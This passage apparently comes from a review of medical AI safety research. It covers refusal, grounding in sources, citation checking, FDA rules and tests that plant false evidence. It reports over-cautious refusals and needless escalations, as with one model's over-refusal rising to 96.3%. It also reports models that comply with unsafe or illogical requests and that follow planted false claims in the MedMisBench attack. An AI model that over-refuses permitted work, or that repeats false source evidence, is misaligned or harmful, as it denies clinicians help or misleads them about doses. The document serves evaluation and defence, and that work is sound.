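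Nakao and Takemoto's comparison is better suited to the question because they paired 14 medical models with their general counterparts. The medical model under-refused less in 7 of the pairs, and the average difference across all 14 favoured the medical models by 3.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Results varied by developer. The UltraMedical models violated the principles less often than their counterparts, while the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models violated them more often. Google's MedGemma did worse than its counterpart in the small version and better in the large one.

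Medical fine-tuning does not weaken refusal in general, but it did in several of the models tested. Fourteen pairs are too few to rule out a modest average effect. A clinic can find out whether fine-tuning weakened refusal in its own product by running the same harmful and harmless requests through the tuned model and the original.

### Requests that make no sense

Some requests call for a refusal because they rest on a falsehood that the model could recognize. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models refuse such requests in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, later published in *npj Digital Medicine*, using pairs of names for the same drug. According to *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, an account from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group involved, the researchers first confirmed that three GPT and two Llama models could match brand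 names with generic names. They then gave each model 50 illogical requests. One stated that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead.

Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, so anyone who followed the note would be taking the same drug. The models had just shown that they knew this, yet they complied with up to 100% of the requests. They had the necessary knowledge but did not use it to question the task. (The false claim here came from the user, but models can also fail to object when it arrives in a supplied document.)

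The researchers changed the prompt, telling the model that it could reject a request and asking it to recall the relevant facts first. They also fine-tuned models on examples of illogical requests. With these changes, the models rejected nearly all illogical requests.

The result is also relevant to medical fine-tuning, since further training can strengthen refusals when the examples include requests the model should reject. An operator using either remedy should also test legitimate requests of the same form, such as a note about a real recall, because the model may have learned to refuse every request to replace one drug with another.

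### Pressure and safety reminders

A team led from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested whether models follow the kind of unsafe orders that hospital staff sometimes receive from superiors, and whether a short reminder helps. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that potentially harmful choices across 20 models fell from 16.6% to 10.1% with the reminder. Nineteen of the 20 models improved. The study appeared in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026.

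According to the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Omar's *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, two investigators wrote 50 short clinical dilemmas, which a model expanded into further versions, and adapted another 100 cases from real discharge recommendations. In one dilemma, staff are asked to perform a procedure without formal consent to keep the operating list on time. Each case had four possible actions, two unsafe and two safe. Some versions added pressure, such as a direct order from a senior doctor, a threat of a bad evaluation or a claim that colleagues had already complied. The reminders were instructions to verify or escalate when an action conflicted with policy or put the patient at risk.

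The supplement's raw counts give lower rates than the published article, but they help show the reminders' effect. With reminders, unsafe choices fell from 11.5% to 7.5% when a senior doctor gave the order, and from 9.6% to 6.6% with no added pressure. Pressure therefore accounted for only a small part of the problem, since models chose an unsafe action in nearly a tenth of cases without it.

The reminders also made models pass more decisions to someone else. Under a senior doctor's order, models chose the fourth option, usually to escalate the matter, 41.1% of the time, up from 27.5%. This rise of about 14 points is much larger than the 4-point fall in unsafe choices, so most of the extra escalations replaced an action that was already safe. In a hospital, each extra escalation would take up a colleague's time.

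This experiment could not measure over-refusal, because every case contained an unsafe request. Nordqvist also notes that the researchers did not measure injuries, treatment outcomes or how often harmful decisions occur in a working hospital.

In their robot test, Nakao and Takemoto gave a general reminder to behave responsibly to the 17 models that had violated the principles in more than 80% of cases. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. Over-refusal did not change consistently across the group, but in the small version of MedGemma it rose from 7.0% to 96.3%, which made the model useless as a controller. Operators therefore need to check how a reminder affects each model's responses to safe requests.

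CARES used more specific reminders. Chen, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the kind of disguise a request used, then warned the model about it. Claude 3.5 Haiku and two small Llama models improved substantially, while GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, improved little.

Patients can also pressure models repeatedly over several messages. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulated emergency consultations in which patients pushed models to depart from guidelines. Two models followed the guidelines in every encounter while instructed to be empathetic. Models can therefore resist pressure from patients, though the study did not measure how well these two communicated.

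### Over-refusal without a refusal

A system can be too cautious without refusing a request. Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*, studied models that check the recommendations of a molecular tumour board, a meeting at which specialists use the genetics of a patient's cancer to choose treatment. They wrote 500 synthetic lung cancer cases, each with a proposed drug, and asked the models to label each proposal as supported, partially supported, unsupported or lacking sufficient information.

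"Partially supported" means that the drug suits the tumour but an oncologist needs to review the patient first, perhaps because the patient is very frail or has already had many treatments. This was the correct label for 60 cases. The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with four kinds of prompt each, and the eight set-ups missed the label in 83.3% to 100% of these cases, even though the prompts explained it and gave examples.

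The most accurate set-up, GPT-4o with a checklist, labelled 29 of the 60 cases unsupported and 31 supported. Ashrafi and colleagues count both errors as over-refusal, but only the 29 "unsupported" labels are over-cautious. They might lead a reader to discard a drug that could help the patient. In the 31 cases labelled "supported", the system approved the drug without the necessary warning, which is closer to under-refusal.

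Over-cautious errors barely affect the benchmark's overall safety score because, for most kinds of planted mistake, a model gets credit for choosing any label except "supported". One GPT-4o set-up scored 90.9 out of 100 on safety but gave the correct label in only 55.4% of cases.

The researchers also built a checker that decides by fixed rules instead of a language model. It missed the "partially supported" label in 6.7% of the 60 cases and labelled 91.2% of all cases correctly. This supports using explicit rules for a narrow task, but the comparison favours the checker because its rules and the benchmark's correct labels share a design. Newer language models might also do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. When the researchers removed the evidence on five genetic profiles, the checker's accuracy on the affected cases fell to 47.9%, mostly because it reported insufficient information.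 Its safety score on those cases was still 91.7.

Two oncologists independently labelled 50 of the cases, many of them chosen because the AI systems had disagreed. One matched the benchmark on all 50 and the other on 34. They agreed almost completely on which drugs were unsupported. Most of their disagreements were about whether the record had enough information to decide, or whether an approved drug was also the best choice. The second oncologist agreed with the benchmark on one of the ten cases it labels as lacking sufficient information. In seven of the 16 disagreements, this oncologist accepted the molecular evidence although details such as the patient's earlier treatment were missing. The benchmark would mark a model wrong for making the same judgment as this practising specialist.

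## How answers are restricted to medical sources and how well the citations hold

A system that answers only from medical sources has to find the right text, stay within it and show the reader where each statement came from. This takes eight steps. Staff choose and date the documents. Software then splits them into passages, turns the question into a search, ranks the results, checks whether they contain enough to answer the question, writes the answer, adds citations and verifies them. An error at any step can produce a wrong answer that looks well sourced.

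Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's reference tool for the maximum daily dose of metformin for a patient whose eGFR is 38. Metformin is a diabetes drug that leaves the body through the kidneys, and the eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate) shows how well the kidneys filter blood. The correct answer is 1,000 mg, the maximum in European product information for an eGFR of 30 to 44. The same source allows up to 3,000 mg a day for people with healthy kidneys and rules the drug out for an eGFR below 30.

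### Choosing and splitting the documents

The hospital's pharmacists decide what the tool may search, perhaps product information, national guidelines and the hospital's own protocols. The typical failure at this step is a superseded document. Until 2016, European product information ruled out metformin for anyone whose kidneys worked as poorly as this patient's. If an old copy stays in the collection, the tool can quote it exactly, cite it correctly and deny her a suitable drug. Each document therefore needs a date or version number, and somebody has to remove it when a new edition appears. (A document can also be false from the start, or an attacker can plant one.)

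Software then cuts each document into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* calls this the most common RAG arrangement. A cut in the wrong place can separate a row of a dose table from its heading. The passage might then read "30–44: 1,000 mg" without naming metformin, so a search for the drug could miss it.

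### Searching and ranking

A keyword search looks for passages that share distinctive words with the question. An embedding search compares meanings, so it can match "weak kidneys" with "renal impairment". Either can miss the dose table here, because the table contains the range 30–44 but not the number 38.

A language model can rewrite the question before the search, for example by adding "eGFR 30 to 44", but a bad rewrite misdirects the search. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, describe a child's case in which the model first suspected parvovirus. The search was based on that guess and missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis, the tick-borne infection ehrlichiosis.

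A model can also choose which sections to retrieve by reading a summary of each one. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this method with keyword and embedding searches of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The summary method found the right section more often while returning fewer sections.

The software ranks the results and keeps only the highest, since extra passages add cost and can distract the model. A passage just below the cut-off is lost. Researchers measure such losses with retrieval recall:

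*retrieval recall* = relevant passages retrieved ÷ all relevant passages in the collection

Suppose the collection holds four relevant passages: the dose table, the rule to stop metformin below 30, advice on how often to test the kidneys, and advice on the starting dose. The tool keeps five results, which are the stopping rule, the testing advice, the 3,000 mg maximum for healthy kidneys, and two passages on other subjects. The dose table ranks seventh, so the tool leaves it out. Recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and the doctor's answer is in one of the two relevant passages it missed.

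### Testing whether the passages suffice

The five passages cover patients with healthy kidneys and patients with an eGFR below 30, but not this patient, whose eGFR is 38. A model that answered from these passages alone might apply the usual maximum because 38 is above 30, and recommend up to three times the correct limit.

The tool should search again instead. If no search finds a limit for her range, it should abstain. It can tell the doctor that it found no maximum dose for an eGFR of 38, show the passages it did find and suggest asking a pharmacist.

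In this case a second search finds the dose table. Recall rises only to 75% because the advice on the starting dose is still missing, but the tool can now answer the question. If the search had found that advice instead of the table, recall would also have been 75%, but the tool would still have had to abstain. A sufficiency test must therefore check for the specific fact needed to answer the question.

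Search scores are a poor test of whether a passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. Kim and colleagues point out that embedding searches rank passages by similarity to the question and can return text that is on the right subject but lacks that evidence. A second model can filter the passages, but it makes errors too. Kim and colleagues trained a filter on experts' judgments of which passages were relevant. It scored 0.62 out of 1 on F1, a measure that falls when a filter discards relevant passages or keeps irrelevant ones.

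The abstention rate shows how often a system stops at this point:

*abstention rate* = questions declined for lack of evidence ÷ all questions

A low abstention rate can mean that the search works well or that the model guesses. To tell the difference, an evaluator has to identify the questions the documents can answer and count abstentions on those separately from the rest.

### Writing, citing and checking the answer

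The model now drafts an answer from the passages. The typical failure at this step is adding information from its training. Suppose the draft contains four statements.

| Statement | Passage cited | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum is 1,000 mg a day | Dose table | Full |
| Stop metformin if the eGFR falls below 30 | Stopping rule | Full |
| Test her kidneys every three to six months | Testing advice | Full |
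| Taking it with food reduces stomach upset | Dose table | None |

Statement-level support is the share of statements that their own citations fully support:

*statement-level support* = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ all statements that need support

Here it is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The advice about food is true, but a doctor who opens the dose table will not find it there. The software could look for a passage that supports the advice, or delete the advice.

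*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim and whether it suits the reader's situation. Software can check that a source exists by looking it up, but to check support it has to compare the claim with the cited text. Judging suitability requires facts about both the patient and the source. For example, a trial in adults may not settle a child's dose.

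A language model usually does the comparison. Some systems first break the answer into single facts, so that one supported fact in a sentence does not hide an unsupported one. (A program can also compare claims with a knowledge graph, a structured store of medical facts.)

A model that judges citations can be too strict or too lenient. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians and GPT-5.5 judged whether 300 claims followed from their cited evidence, and the model agreed with the physicians on 91.3%. Most disagreements were about claims that needed one further step of medical reasoning. The physicians accepted 82% of such claims, while GPT-5.5 accepted 68%.

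One such claim was that an eGFR of 72 requires no dose adjustment. The cited text advised against the drug below 30. A physician may reasonably accept that inference, but it would be wrong for metformin at an eGFR of 38, where the drug is allowed at a lower maximum dose. A strict judge is therefore safer for doses, even though it will flag some statements that a physician would accept.

### Real citations that do not support the claim

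Language models used to be notorious for inventing references. Current models more often cite a real article that has nothing to do with the claim. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers prompted models to cite articles from PubMed, the main index of medical research, in answers about rare diseases, then looked up every identifier. Of the 577 citations Claude Opus 4.6 gave, 78.9% were real articles unrelated to the subject, 15.3% were relevant and 5.9% did not exist. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar pattern, with 82.8% real but unrelated. A check that only confirmed that the articles existed would have passed about 94% of Claude's citations.

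Retrieval reduces this problem because the model can cite text it has been given, but the citation may still be wrong. In an example from Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used 400 mg to measure how the body processes the drug. The study did not address which dose was safest.

SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, automatically checks whether the web sources a model cites support its answer to a medical question. It collects the sources and has a language model judge them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that half or more of the responses were not fully supported. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that this problem also affected models with retrieval.

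SourceCheckup's result is for whole responses, and a single unsupported statement makes a response fail. If an answer has ten statements and each has an independent 95% chance of being supported, only about 60% of answers will be fully supported. The share of individual statements that are supported can therefore be much higher than 50% even when only 50% of responses are fully supported. The statement-level figure is more informative for a doctor who wants one dose, while the response-level figure matters more for a patient who will follow the whole answer.

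### Instructing a model and enforcing the rule

An operator can instruct a model in the system prompt to answer only from the supplied passages and to indicate when they do not contain the answer. As with refusal rules, the model may not comply and can still add a fact from its training.

Developers can also train a model to cite faithfully. In *MedAgent-R1*, physicians found that the cited evidence did not support 29.9% of sampled claims from a model trained only for correct outcomes, compared with 5.2% for a version also trained for faithfulness. The researchers deliberately oversampled doubtful claims, so the gap between the models is more informative than either rate alone.

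Software outside the model can enforce the restriction to medical sources. With verbatim extraction, the model only selects a passage and the program copies it onto the screen, so the model cannot alter details such as a dose. Alternatively, the model writes out a quotation and the program searches for the same words in the source. The program can then block any statement that has no matching quotation or that a judging model labels as unsupported.

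An exact match proves only that the quoted words are in the source. The tool could correctly quote the 3,000 mg maximum for metformin but leave out the lower maximum for patients with reduced kidney function.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured how well models cite sources when relying on instructions alone. They gave 14 models the same retrieved guideline sections for 222 questions and told each model to attach a short verbatim quotation to every clinical claim. A program compared the quotations with the source, allowing for small differences in formatting. A judging model then assessed whether the quotations supported every detail of the claim. For the claims that failed, the researchers searched the same sections for better quotations. Some results are below, as percentages of each model's claims.

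| Model | Has a verbatim quotation | Fully supported by it | Fully supported after the search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

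Most of the models almost always quoted as instructed, but the quotations often left part of the claim unsupported. This gap was largest for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5. Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's quotations supported part of the claim, but only 37.1% of its claims were fully supported. The search for better quotations raised this to 85.1%, so in most cases the guideline contained the evidence but the model had quoted too little of it.

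A hospital that blocked every claim its quotations didn't fully support would delete 63% of Claude Opus 5's claims, even though the guidelines support most of the deleted claims. If the software first looked for better quotations, it would delete about 15%.

The small models failed at an earlier step. GPT-4.1-mini attached no citation to about half its claims, and Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed the wording of its quotations. An operator who picks a small model to save money may need stronger enforcement, although GPT-5-mini had the best result of the 14 models.

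The researchers wrote the questions, with a model's help, to be answerable from the guidelines. Their results therefore provide little evidence about abstention or about working clinicians' questions that no guideline covers.

### How well each stage works

Early benchmarks of medical RAG, such as MIRAGE in 2024, mainly scored whether the final answer to an exam-style question was right. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts score retrieval, the choice of evidence and the answers separately. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, each answered 100 questions from patients and 100 cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with and without retrieved passages. The team used expert answers to list 1,924 "must-have" facts that good responses should contain.

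Retrieval performed badly. Only 21.8% of the 16 highest-ranked passages contained a must-have fact, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 did. A search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of this in its answer. Together, the passages covered 53.6% of the must-have facts for patients' questions and 27.8% for the exam cases. Coverage is close to retrieval recall, but the experts could measure it without labelling every passage in the collection. Exam cases often depend on facts that do not resemble the wording of the question, such as a finding that separates two similar diseases.

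Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were relevant. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages available to it, and Llama cited 27.4%. About a third of Llama's references did not come from the retrieved passages at all. The researchers checked a sample of these and could not confirm the existence of 77.2% of them.

With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's responses that the experts judged factual fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell by one percentage point. Both models also left out more of the must-have facts. When the passages lacked a needed fact, Llama included it 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered without any passages. Retrieval seems to have made Llama less likely to use facts from its training. A strictly grounded system is meant to behave this way, but it should then flag to the reader that something is missing.

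GPT-4o's statements were factual almost as often when they cited an irrelevant passage (95.2%) as when they cited a relevant one (97.1%). A reviewer who checks only whether an answer is true will therefore miss most bad citations.

Kim and colleagues then had the model rewrite each question before the search, and used their filter to remove irrelevant passages. They tested nine models on another 2,374 exam-style questions. All nine did better with this improved retrieval than with ordinary retrieval, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.6 points higher than it did without retrieval. But GPT-5.4 scored 2.6 points lower with ordinary retrieval than with none, and about one point lower with the improved version, though the smaller drop could be chance. On published clinical cases, GPT-5.4 scored five points lower with ordinary retrieval than without retrieval.

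The researchers suggest that strong models already know most of what common medical collections contain, so retrieved passages add little and can mislead. But the benchmarks mostly test established knowledge. They rarely include last month's guideline, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's record. No model can have learned these in training, and they are the main reasons to use retrieval in a hospital. An operator should use its own questions to compare its system with the same model without retrieval, and repeat the comparison after changing the model or the documents.

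Retrieval works much better when the relevant document is known in advance. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a model checked 213 prescriptions with and without information from the drugs' package inserts. The share of prescriptions about which it made false statements fell from 19.7% without the inserts to 4.7% with them. Nearly half of the errors made without the inserts were wrong dosing advice. Eight of the ten errors that remained with the inserts concerned interactions between drugs, mostly in prescriptions for several drugs, where the model had to combine information from more than one insert.

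### Chatbots limited to a cancer information service

In Japan, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, tested the effect of limiting a public chatbot to one trusted source. They built GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 versions of three chatbots: one drew on the National Cancer Center's information service, one on Google results and one on no source. Each chatbot received 62 questions in Japanese, half of which the cancer service's website could answer. Clinicians marked an answer as a hallucination if it contained invented or incorrect information or an unsupported claim that could cause medical harm.

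| Source and model | Answered, of 31 covered questions | Hallucinations | Answered, of 31 questions not covered | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer service, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancer service, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google, GPT-4 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 28 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| None, GPT-4 | 31 | 12 | 31 | 11 |
| None, GPT-3.5 | 31 | 15 | 31 | 10 |

The GPT-4 chatbot with the cancer service abstained on 40 of 62 questions (65%). It was right to abstain on 31 of them, because the website did not cover them, but the information was there for the other nine. The GPT-3.5 version wrongly abstained only once but gave two answers with hallucinations. A service for frightened patients might prefer GPT-4's errors, as long as it refers people to a human adviser when it cannot answer their questions.

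Google results helped much less. When the Google chatbots answered questions that the cancer service did not cover, 6 of GPT-4's 16 answers and 11 of GPT-3.5's 22 contained hallucinations, which is no better than the rate with no source. Both Google chatbots recommended a mushroom when asked which one works best against cancer. Nishisako and colleagues attribute such answers to unreliable pages in the search results, though they did not check the pages.

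The chatbots abstained because the prompt included an instruction to admit when they did not know. With the cancer service as the source, they abstained on every question it did not cover, which is encouraging. But the researchers had chosen those questions because the website had nothing on them. The metformin search is a harder test because it returns several passages about the right drug but none about the right range. The study was also small, and both models are now old.

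### Reference tools for clinicians

Two of the best-known commercial tools of this kind are OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, part of a long-established medical reference service. The product review *OpenEvidence* lists the tool's licensing deals as of April 2026 with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA journals, Cochrane and others. OpenEvidence is funded by advertising and free for verified health professionals in Canada.

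OpenEvidence's references are almost always real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, gave it 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations it returned. They confirmed no fabricated reference and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most of the references were recent and came from prominent journals. The team did not test whether the references supported the claims, which is where the models in the studies above usually failed.

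Two larger comparisons in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether such tools answer better than general models. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Three AI models judged the answers to 500 benchmark questions. Three physicians rated the answers to another 100 questions, based on real queries from physicians, without knowing which system had produced each answer. The general models did better on all three sets of questions.

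OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, arguing that general models had probably seen the benchmark questions in training and alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest. UpToDate's owner objected to the small set of physician questions, which the researchers had not released in full. Oermann stood by the study. The objection about training data is serious for the benchmarks but does not apply to the 100 physician questions, which two outside experts told Spichak were the most convincing part of the study.

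Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. In their study, 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that other physicians had asked OpenEvidence. The evaluators did not know which system wrote each answer. On accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 to OpenEvidence in 14.7%, and rated the rest as ties. OpenEvidence also beat Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its largest lead was in the quality of its sources.

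OpenEvidence supplied the questions, sent out the surveys and paid the physicians, though none of the researchers belongs to the company. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller on questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, and among physicians without an account with the company.

The source ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. In the main analysis, physicians saw each answer without its citations, so they judged source quality from the text alone. Results were similar for a second group that saw the citations, but the median time to submit a comparison was 127 seconds, which leaves little time to read two answers and open their references. Physicians who rated the verifiability of the same pair also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

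The Oermann study scored correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, but not citations. A hospital choosing between these tools can learn from both comparisons which answers physicians liked. To check whether the citations support the answers, the hospital would have to sample some answers and compare each statement with the cited text.

### Why US rules ask for a reviewable basis

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law exempts software for clinicians that meets four criteria, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA interprets them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as guidelines and test results, and must support a clinician's decision. Under the fourth criterion,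 it must let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A tool that meets all four criteria can reach clinicians without FDA device review. The clinician then becomes the main check on each recommendation and must be able to see the basis for it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, links the fourth criterion to automation bias, in which a clinician may follow bad advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt.

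The FDA recommends that developers identify their sources, with a date or version for guidelines, and explain in plain language how they developed and tested the software. The software should also show what information about the patient is missing. In the metformin case, it should show the doctor the dose table, the edition it came from and the date of the eGFR. If that test is a year old, the answer may be wrong for the patient even though every citation supports it.

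The choice of documents also matters under the second criterion, because the FDA expects information from "well-understood and accepted sources", such as textbooks, peer-reviewed research and clinical guidelines. Software remains a device if it bases a specific diagnosis on information it cannot trace to such sources.

Citations do not satisfy the fourth criterion when the clinician has no time to read them. The FDA therefore does not exempt software for critical, urgent decisions, such as a tool that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. Software that advises patients is not exempt either, because the exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals.

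At the briefing, an official confirmed that software built on a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it lets clinicians review the basis for its output well enough. The FDA has no specific recommendations on what usability testing would prove this. Its guidance is not legally binding, so developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

### Whether clinicians open the sources

The law requires that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation, but it doesn't require them to review it. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, some American and Dutch doctors described checking the references. One chose the search tool Perplexity because it lists its sources. Others reread the answer, questioned the model further or relied on instinct. A Dutch doctor said "you have to use your own gut" to tell a suitable answer from a strange one.

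German trainees in general practice gave similar accounts in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. Most often they compared answers with guidelines and references they already used, and some checked the sources the model gave. One pointed out that recognizing an error takes prior knowledge. Inexperienced clinicians therefore most need to open the source, because their instinct is least reliable.

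These interviews record what clinicians say they do, and they may be less careful on a busy day. The interviews also do not show how often anyone opens a citation. The tools' design makes regular checking unlikely. Lotan and colleagues' figures work out to about 33 citations per answer, far more than a doctor can read between patients. Zhang, Chen and colleagues cite research in which readers often took the mere presence of citations as proof.

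A short quotation beside each claim would make checking much quicker, because the doctor could read "30–44: 1,000 mg" from the dose table without leaving the page. In its January 2026 revision, the FDA likewise advised developers to avoid information overload and show the most relevant information first.

Omissions are as hard to spot in quoted text as in a summary. A tool can give the correct dose of metformin, with every citation accurate, but leave out the rule to stop the drug below an eGFR of 30. A doctor would have to know the rule already to notice that it was missing.

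## What models do when the source is false

A hospital's reference tool can mislead a doctor if one of its sources is wrong, even if the hospital restricts the tool to approved documents and checks every citation. Suppose a pharmacist updating the metformin table types 3,000 mg instead of 1,000 mg in the row for an eGFR of 30 to 44. The search finds the table, the model copies the dose, and the checking software confirms that the cited row supports it. The answer scores 100% on statement-level support, but it gives the doctor a limit three times the correct one.

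Researchers call an answer faithful if it follows the supplied text. Developers want faithful models because a model that departs from its sources may add errors from its training. But a model trained to follow its sources will also follow wrong ones, whether the falsehood comes from a typing error, a fraudulent trial or an attacker.

A model that repeats the wrong dose from the mistyped table has used the table as evidence, as the hospital asked it to. This failure differs from obeying a planted command because the table contains no instruction.

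### Trials of mustard gas and bowling balls

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested how far models will follow false evidence. They started with 203 questions based on Cochrane reviews, which combine trial results on a medical question. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and comes with the trial reports needed to answer it, usually one to three.

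The researchers had GPT-5-mini replace the treatment throughout each question and its reports, leaving the rest unchanged. They made four versions of each question.

| Replacement | Examples | What a careful reader should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Invented word | "blirbex" | The treatment is unknown |
| Unrelated medicine | insulin, penicillin | It is probably the wrong treatment for the condition |
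| Everyday object | bowling ball, SIM card | It is not a treatment |
| Toxic or illicit substance | mustard gas, heroin | It is dangerous |

GPT-5-mini refused to write three of the toxic versions, which left 809 altered questions. The team named the collection MedCounterFact and gave it to nine models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven open-weight models, including one trained for medicine. It calculated two rates:

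*uncertain rate* = answers of "uncertain" ÷ all answers

*evidence adherence rate* = answers that match the original review's conclusion ÷ all answers

If the real trials found that a drug worked better than a placebo, and the altered reports attribute that result to heroin, answering that heroin works better counts as adherence. High adherence is therefore good on the original questions but worrying on the toxic ones.

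Without the trial reports, the models answered "uncertain" more often, so they could sometimes tell that a treatment was implausible. With the reports, they gave largely the same answers to the altered questions as to the originals. Their answers were similar whether the treatment was mustard gas or an invented word.

Telling the models to answer as experienced clinicians and Cochrane reviewers made no difference. A sceptical prompt told them to question whether each claim was plausible and to lean towards "uncertain" if it was not, which raised the rate of "uncertain" answers somewhat. Even with this prompt, each model's average rate was less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones. Llama's 405-billion-parameter model was about as insensitive to the changes as its 8-billion-parameter model, and the medical model did no better.

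A judge model found no refusals in 1,600 sampled answers, and the researchers' check of 100 cases supported its judgments. Refusal training probably didn't help because it mostly teaches models to recognize harmful requests, whereas here the request to compare two treatments was ordinary and the danger was in the evidence.

The models' written reasoning rarely identified the problem. In one exception, a model noted that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and questioned the article. More often, a model that noticed something odd explained it away, for example by suggesting that "SIM card" meant a flat, absorbable material. For toxic substances, up to 80% of answers based on the altered reports showed no hesitation.

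Mo and colleagues also examined how one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, represented the word "toaster" internally. After about six mentions in the altered reports, the representation was much like those of real treatments. Inserting the word at random into other trial text did not have this effect, so the change came from the coherent account of toasters as a treatment.

The team tried two remedies on two small models. The first remedy used a separate model to flag implausible or dangerous evidence. The second had the model answer from its own knowledge before it saw the reports. Both remedies slightly increased uncertainty, but the models still tended to accept the evidence, even when the prompt pointed out what was wrong with it.

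Some of these answers are more reasonable than they look because the test is artificial. Only the treatment's name changed, so the reports still described a real trial. In one case about children with earache, Qwen2.5-7B wrote "hammer (ibuprofen)", apparently because it inferred which drug the trial had tested. It answered that pain relief was "higher" with the hammer than with a placebo, but added that the report did not fully support the comparison. "Higher" is a fair reading of the trial if "hammer" is a slip for ibuprofen, but a useful assistant would have pointed out the slip. The models also had to answer from the supplied reports, which all contained the same substitution. A real search might have found a report that contradicted them.

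The invented words show why the right behaviour is hard to define. A model cannot distinguish "blirbex" from the name of a drug approved after its training, and a good reference tool should base its answers about a new drug on that drug's trials. The models' mistake was to trust the sources on mustard gas in the same way.

Models could also give bad answers without a false source. GPT-5-mini, with no reports and free to answer in its own words, was asked to compare mustard gas with a short course of HIV drugs for preventing transmission. It ignored the mustard gas and answered as if the question were about the HIV drug zidovudine.

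### One false sentence beside an exam question

Most errors in a hospital's documents are less obvious than a trial of bowling balls, and Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested more plausible ones in *MedMisBench*. They took 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five existing collections, mostly of exam-style questions, and had a model write one sentence supporting each answer option. The sentence for the correct option was true and the others were false. They asked each question alone, then with one of the false sentences, and then with all the sentences.

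The team tested 11 configurations of seven models, running four of the models at two levels of reasoning effort. One false sentence reduced average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. The attack success rate, meaning the share of questions that a model first answered correctly and then got wrong, averaged 51.5%. In 45.4% of cases the model switched to the option that the false sentence supported, so most failures came from accepting the claim rather than from general confusion. Some of the results are below, as percentages.

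| Model | Accuracy, question alone | Accuracy, one false claim | Attack success, one false claim | Attack success, true and false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high reasoning) | 83.5 | 29.9 | 65.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 81.3 | 53.0 | 36.1 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (medium reasoning) | 77.6 | 37.2 | 54.0 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (medium reasoning) | 75.6 | 47.5 | 39.9 | 6.1 |
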